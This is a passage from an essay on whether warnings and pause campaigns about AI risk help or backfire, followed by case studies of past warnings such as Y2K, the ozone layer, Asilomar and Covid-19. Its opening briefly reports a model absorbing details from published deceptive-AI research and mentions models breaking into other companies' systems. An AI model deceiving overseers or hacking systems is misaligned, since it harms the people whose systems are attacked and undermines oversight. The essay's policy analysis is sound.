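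The results come from small models answering questions about imagined situations, and a large model with tools and a real task could behave differently. The extra documents were also synthetic and written for the purpose. Nobody has measured the effect of warnings separately from that of novels and films, which have portrayed murderous machines for a century. At least one related incident has happened in practice. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 had absorbed details of a fictional company from transcripts its researchers had published while studying deceptive AI. Anthropic had to correct this in later training.

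People who take this risk seriously could stop writing about misaligned AI, but researchers and governments can't deal with a problem that nobody describes. AI companies choose their training data, so they can filter out the most harmful documents or add better examples. Asking a handful of developers to do this is much easier than asking everyone else to stay silent.

### Could a campaign for a pause backfire?

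The researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that pausing AI development out of worry could increase the danger. She wrote that safety researchers learn by experimenting on capable models, and that a pause would deprive them of newer ones. Development would move to countries that had not joined the pause. Chips would also keep improving, so when the pause ended, companies could suddenly train much stronger models, leaving less time to adapt to each step.

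The last objection depends on what investors do. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys rises by 40 per cent a year, and companies triple their spending on training each year. If both trends continued during a two-year pause, the first models afterwards could use about 18 times as much computing power as the last ones before it. If spending stayed flat because nobody was allowed to use the chips, they could use about twice as much. A pause that also limited the building of data centres would therefore be much safer in this respect than one that only banned training runs. The objection about experiments has weakened since 2023, because models that break into other companies' systems already give researchers dangerous behaviour to study.

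Some people who fear extinction from AI also think that campaigning can backfire. Telling a government that AI could soon hack almost anything may make its generals want such a system, much as a letter about atomic bombs led Roosevelt to set up a committee. And if campaigners talk only about smaller harms, politicians may pass a law against those harms and consider the matter closed, which would be an example of single-action bias. Those who favour modest rules answer that governments rarely take drastic action over a theoretical risk, and that a country that already has some rules and inspectors could react faster to a serious incident. Both sides could agree to state the real reasons for their proposals.

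The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the fear of AI, worried in a 2023 interview that this fear could go too far. He still thought people should be somewhat more concerned than they were, but public opinion was changing so fast that he could imagine it running out of control and ending in a permanent ban. He considered this unlikely but thought it would be tragic, because he believes every path to a really great future leads through superintelligence, and because humanity might meanwhile destroy itself in another way, perhaps with an engineered virus.

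Rob Bensinger of MIRI, an institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, replied that never building advanced AI would indeed be a catastrophe, but he thought people were far more likely to do too little. He expected some overreaction even in futures that turn out well. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, which reports the exchange, mostly sides with him. It doubts that a ban could last for ever, and would prefer a ban to a gamble with much more than a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone. A later generation could repeal a ban that went too far, if people had survived the other dangers in the meantime.

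## What past warnings achieved

Bostrom and Bensinger disagreed about whether people are more likely to do too much about a danger or too little. Past warnings should help settle this, but it is often hard to tell which ones worked. When nothing bad happens after a warning, either people prevented the harm or the danger was small to begin with.

When people have prepared for a danger, a quiet outcome is usually weak evidence that the danger was minor, even though the preparedness paradox makes that conclusion tempting. Suppose Maria thinks there is an even chance that some danger is serious. If it is a false alarm, nothing will happen. If it is serious and people prepare well, there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing will happen. If people prepare well and nothing happens, she should lower her estimate only from 50 per cent to about 47. If nobody had prepared, and a serious danger had only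 a 20 per cent chance of passing quietly, she should lower it to about 17 per cent. The best test of a warning is therefore what happened in places that ignored it.

The warnings people remember are also unrepresentative. *Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, describes experts whom officials ignored before Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and other disasters. Anyone who starts from a disaster can usually find somebody who foresaw it, but that doesn't show how often such people are right, because few writers look for ignored experts who predicted disasters that never came, or for the engineer whose boss listened and fixed the problem.

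### Y2K

Programmers had long saved space by storing years as two digits, so computers might read 2000 as 1900. American government and business spent about $100 billion on the problem, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Worldwide estimates run from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas warns in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that the evidence for them is poor.

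Martyn Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on Y2K, lists serious faults that people found in time. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. When a Swedish nuclear plant set its clocks forward as a test, the computers shut down the reactor. About one in ten Visa card terminals could not handle cards that expired after 1999.

These examples show that some repairs were necessary, but not that dangerous faults were common. The food company Kraft tested 832 of its machinery controllers. Only 83 used dates, and about three of those had a fault. In early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, to fail. By the end of that year, tests suggested that only 0.001 per cent would.

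Most of the failures that did occur were brief. Some Medicare payments came late, bus ticket machines jammed in Australia, and the Pentagon lost satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a botched repair. The worst case that Thomas describes was in nine British hospitals, where software miscalculated women's ages from January 2000 and more than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. The error went undetected for months, until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed how many babies were being born with the condition.

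The economist John Quiggin argued in 1999 that most organisations should just fix Y2K faults as they appeared. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) compares countries that prepared heavily with countries that did not. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks, but neither country had serious trouble. Unprepared schools and small businesses in English-speaking countries also had few problems, which is useful evidence because they used much the same equipment as their better-prepared neighbours.

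The contrast with Italy is weaker than it looks. Thomas quotes figures showing that Americans spent $195 per telephone line on Y2K in 1999 and Italians spent $97, so Italy did a good deal. Late starters also benefited from earlier work. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank helped to set up, reports that repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996 but only a few cents later, once programmers had better tools. Some organisations set their computer clocks back to delay the problem. Governments also kept quiet about failures. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the center, although the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found reliable news reports of incidents there.

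The comparison therefore makes a worldwide collapse look unlikely, but it can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. Quiggin replies that if Italy could safely rely on American work, Australia could have done the same. He may be right about Australia, but some country had to do the work that others relied on. His best evidence predates the deadline. Consultants expected about a third of all failures to occur during 1999, because many systems handle future dates. When nobody reported a critical system failing that year, he predicted that 2000 would be quiet too.

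Both men may be right about the systems they knew, because a check is worth more when a failure would cost more. Thomas audited the work for Britain's air traffic control, while Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that he sat on the board of an organisation that mainly produced reports and was advised to check its microwave ovens. Suppose that one system in 100 has a fault and that checking a system costs $1,000. If a failure would cost $20,000, a check prevents an average loss of only $200 and isn't worth doing. If a failure would cost $1 million, it prevents an average loss of $10,000. Waiting for a failure also works only if somebody will notice it, and the hospitals did not notice theirs.

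Managers had a reason to check too much, because they would take the blame for a failure but hardly any for an unnecessary check. Neither the American nor the Australian government properly compared the costs with the benefits afterwards, so nobody knows how much of the money was wasted. According to Slate, many people decided that the whole thing had been a ruse.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. They called for a boycott of CFC sprays, which then accounted for about half of all CFC use. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half.

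Companies responded before the law required it. SC Johnson, which makes household products, says it removed CFC propellants from its production lines in June 1975. It and some competitors then advertised against CFCs. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) reports that almost every American company had switched by the time the US government banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, who wrote the paper, worked on the later treaty.

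Shoppers gave up very little, since they could buy a different spray or a roll-on deodorant. The alternative propellants were also cheaper, which was part of the reason Mexican companies switched. But a low price was not always enough. European companies sold CFC-free sprays in the United States, where public worry seems to have led companies to switch, while the industry kept using CFCs in Europe.

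Public concern did less to reduce the uses of CFCs that shoppers could not see. Companies kept finding new uses for them in foam and solvents, and by 1987 world production of the two main CFCs was almost back to its 1974 level. In 1985, British scientists had reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole. The treaty required industrial countries to halve production by 1998, and later amendments ended production almost entirely.

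The Montreal Protocol gave governments good reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer members' extra costs. The United States would have gained even by acting alone, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated the cost of complying at about $21 billion and the benefit to Americans of acting alone at about $1.4 trillion, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer.

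DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, first resisted controls and then supported them. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that the company's economic interests helped shape the treaty, because CFCs were becoming less profitable and an international ban would create a market for more expensive chemicals. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* goes further, crediting substitutes with making political action possible. But companies also develop substitutes because they expect regulation. DuPont largely stopped looking for CFC replacements around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed in the mid-1980s, when they seemed likely again. In 1987 experts still expected the new chemicals to cost three to five times as much as CFCs.

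By 2017, countries had ended 99 per cent of their production of controlled ozone-depleting substances. In a 2022 assessment, scientists working for the United Nations expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. The 2025 ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to the American agencies NASA and NOAA, though its size varies with the weather.

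Chemists understand ozone reactions well enough to simulate a world without the Montreal Protocol. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues found that if CFC use had kept growing steadily, two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. This is much better evidence of an averted disaster than anyone has for Y2K. Scientists can also detect violations of the treaty by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC, later traced much of the gas to eastern China, and then saw the emissions fall.

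### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals into a common gut bacterium, but dropped the plan after a colleague objected. In July 1974 a committee he chaired asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they had discussed the risks. Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that everybody apparently complied. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California, ended the moratorium and drew up safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health required the researchers it funded to follow rules based on these, and companies followed them voluntarily.

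The feared organisms never appeared. Even after officials had gradually relaxed most of the rules, scientists did a vast number of experiments without causing an epidemic, which is good evidence that the original danger was very small. Some scientists thought so at the time. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the call for a moratorium but soon changed his mind, and he and two other prominent biologists voted against the organisers' document at Asilomar.

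Berg's committee may still have been right to ask for a pause. A few months' delay is worth accepting if there is even a small chance of a new cancer-causing infection. Grace reports that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. The rules did bring one lasting benefit by making newcomers to the field more careful, since many had been handling microbes carelessly.

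It is also unclear whether the rules would have worked if the danger had been real. Grace imagines organisms that escape from a laboratory about once a month, and precautions that halve the rate. The precautions would halve the harm if the organisms caused stomach aches, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if a single escape would devastate civilisation. The weakened bacteria that scientists developed for safer experiments also turned out to be hardier than the scientists had believed.

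The people at Asilomar were not neutral judges either, because they wanted to continue their research and avoid outside regulation. Berg later observed that they acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not their own, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*. The moratorium shows that a small group of scientists can stop experiments for a few months, but not that they would give up a valuable line of research permanently.

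Grace wanted to know whether people had ever dealt successfully with a danger resembling advanced AI. A related AI Impacts page, *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), looks for efforts that began at least 15 years ahead, against a new and complicated danger that few leading scientists took seriously, with little chance to learn from mistakes. It lists only four examples that fit these criteria reasonably well. Three are actions Leo Szilard took on nuclear weapons, and the fourth is a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells. The page doesn't assess whether they worked. Asilomar doesn't qualify, because the scientists there were worried about experiments they could already do.

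The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* searched for cases where private actors had limited a technology with little help from government, and found six. Such efforts seem more likely when the risk is obvious, the field is small, respected scientists and journals support them, and the government looks ready to step in otherwise.

### Biological weapons after the ban

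Berg and his colleagues deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, had supposedly dealt with them already by banning their development and stockpiling. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union helped write the convention but then secretly expanded its own programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Some of them used the new genetic methods to make antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

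In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they learned the full size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

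The convention did not provide for inspections. A state could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating as well, so their fear of these weapons became a reason to make more. The ban restrained states that were already willing to stop, but it gave its signatories no way to show each other that they were complying.

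### The Newfoundland cod

Canada had far more control over the cod off Newfoundland. It took charge of the waters within 200 miles of its coast in 1977 and could limit most of the catch by itself. By the mid-1980s, inshore fishermen were warning that the cod were getting smaller and scarcer. In 1986 they paid for an independent review, which concluded that government scientists had overestimated the stock. The scientists had relied partly on the catches of offshore trawlers, which can stay high until a stock collapses because crews find the last dense shoals.

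The government's own scientists soon agreed there were fewer fish than they had thought. They advised a catch limit of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, but the minister set it at 235,000 because a deep cut would have closed fish plants and cost thousands of jobs. In July 1992 Canada had to close the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their work. The government expected the ban to last two years but did not formally end it until 2024.

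Unusually cold water and foreign trawlers also harmed the stock, so the lower catch limit might not have saved it. Almost everyone involved wanted the cod to survive, but the inshore fishermen who noticed the decline could not set the limit, unlike the cattle owners of Törbel, who made their own rules. The minister who could set it had to choose between certain job losses that year and a collapse whose timing the scientists could not predict.

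### Pandemic warnings before 2020

Many people warned of a pandemic long before Covid-19. In 2016 a commission of experts recommended spending an extra $4.5 billion a year worldwide on preparation, and estimated that pandemics would cost about $60 billion in an average year. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Bank and the World Health Organization, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Governments did not provide money on the scale the commission recommended. Day and Dennis, who write about business strategy, think this is the usual result when a warning is credible but the timing of the danger is uncertain. They give Bill Gates's 2015 talk on pandemics as an example.

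The preparedness paradox and actual false alarms both make spending on preparation unpopular. France bought large stocks of masks and vaccines for the 2009 swine flu, which proved milder than officials had feared. Critics mocked the health minister for overreacting. The state then let its mask reserve shrink from well over a billion to fewer than 200 million by early 2020. The United States also did not replace most of the tens of millions of high-quality masks it gave out in 2009.

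Preparedness plans were a poor guide to how well countries handled Covid-19. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, and both later had high death rates. South Korea did better early on because of its recent experience with MERS, another coronavirus disease. After a MERS outbreak killed 38 people there in 2015, the country changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, and it approved its first Covid-19 test in early February 2020.

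Some of the warnings did help. Researchers who had studied SARS and MERS already knew which part of a coronavirus a vaccine should target and how to stabilise it. Britain authorised a Covid-19 vaccine less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. That work saved millions of lives, though the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

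### Climate change

Warnings about climate change have had mixed results. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney told the US government that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the world by about 3°C, which is still close to the best estimate. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992. But the world's emissions from fossil fuels were about two-thirds higher in 2025 than in 1990.

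Projections of future warming have nevertheless fallen:

| Who made the projection | What it assumed | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 2014 | No further efforts to cut emissions | 3.7–4.8°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2015 | Policies at the time | 3.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2025 | Policies at the time | 2.6°C |

The first row is a conditional forecast, so the last two rows make a fairer comparison. Even there, part of the drop comes from better data and from economic changes that had little to do with climate policy. Many older scenarios also assumed the world would burn more coal than was ever likely.

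Worry probably explains much of the rest. Electricity from new solar plants became about 90 per cent cheaper between 2010 and 2023. Voters who feared climate change and nuclear power had supported the German subsidies that created much of the early market. Chinese companies then expanded production, largely for commercial reasons. As with CFCs, concern helped create a cheaper substitute, which then spread among people who were not concerned.

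This has made the worst outcomes less likely, but the expected outcome is still not safe. The central estimate of 2.6°C of warming is far above the 1.5°C limit that governments said in 2015 they would try to keep to, and warming could be higher still if the climate is more sensitive than scientists expect.

### Which features go with success

Here are the seven cases, with the better responses nearer the top:

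| Case | Visible harm | Who had to act | Cost of a substitute | Ability to verify | Time available | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Little before 1985 | Few producers, many users | Low for sprays, higher for cooling | Good | Decades | Everyone |
| Y2K | Faults in tests | Millions of owners | High, but falling fast | Good, by testing | About five years | Mostly the system's owner |
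| Recombinant DNA | None | A small field | A short delay | Fair | Months | Researchers and the public |
| Climate change | Slow at first, now plain | Every country | High, now often low | Good for fossil fuels | Decades | Mostly poorer countries and later generations |
| Pandemics | Earlier outbreaks, often abroad | Most governments | Modest, but due every year | Poor | Unknown | Everyone, especially the old |
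| Cod | Smaller fish | Mainly one government | Thousands of jobs | Poor | About six years | Fishing towns |
| Biological weapons | None, then a hidden leak | A few states | Giving up a secret advantage | Very poor | Decades | Mostly potential victims abroad |

People seem to have responded best when the alternative was cheap, or became cheap, and when they could verify the danger or monitor each other. Having few decision-makers did not guarantee success. Canada could have closed most of its cod fishery alone but did not do so in time. Having plenty of time did not guarantee success either. Visible harm helped prompt South Korea to respond, but it was not always necessary, since American shoppers gave up CFC sprays a decade before anyone reported the ozone hole.

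These patterns are only suggestive. If six features had no effect, and a coin toss decided whether each case had each one, there would still be about a 55 per cent chance that at least one feature matched either success or failure in at least six of the seven cases. The cases were also chosen because they are famous, and the real features are connected, since a cheap substitute often appears because governments have begun to act.

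Two studies of larger collections of warnings reached opposite conclusions. In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms about health or the environment. They judged that only four clearly were false alarms and that most of the others involved a real or unresolved risk. In 2011 Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who doubted the danger of global warming, collected 26 past alarms that they considered similar to the alarm over warming. They judged that none of the forecasts had proved correct. Both teams had to decide what counted as an alarm and as proof, and both studied lists drawn up to make a point, not representative samples.

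Researchers have better data on protest. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. But these campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Unlike people who want to bring down a dictator, people who fear a new technology are often unsure who is responsible and what they want done.

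Jon Agnone's 2007 study of the American environmental movement from 1960 to 1998 found that Congress passed more environmental laws when there had been more protests, and that public opinion had more influence on Congress at those times. But an event such as an oil spill can lead both the public to protest and politicians to act, so some of those laws might have passed without the protests.
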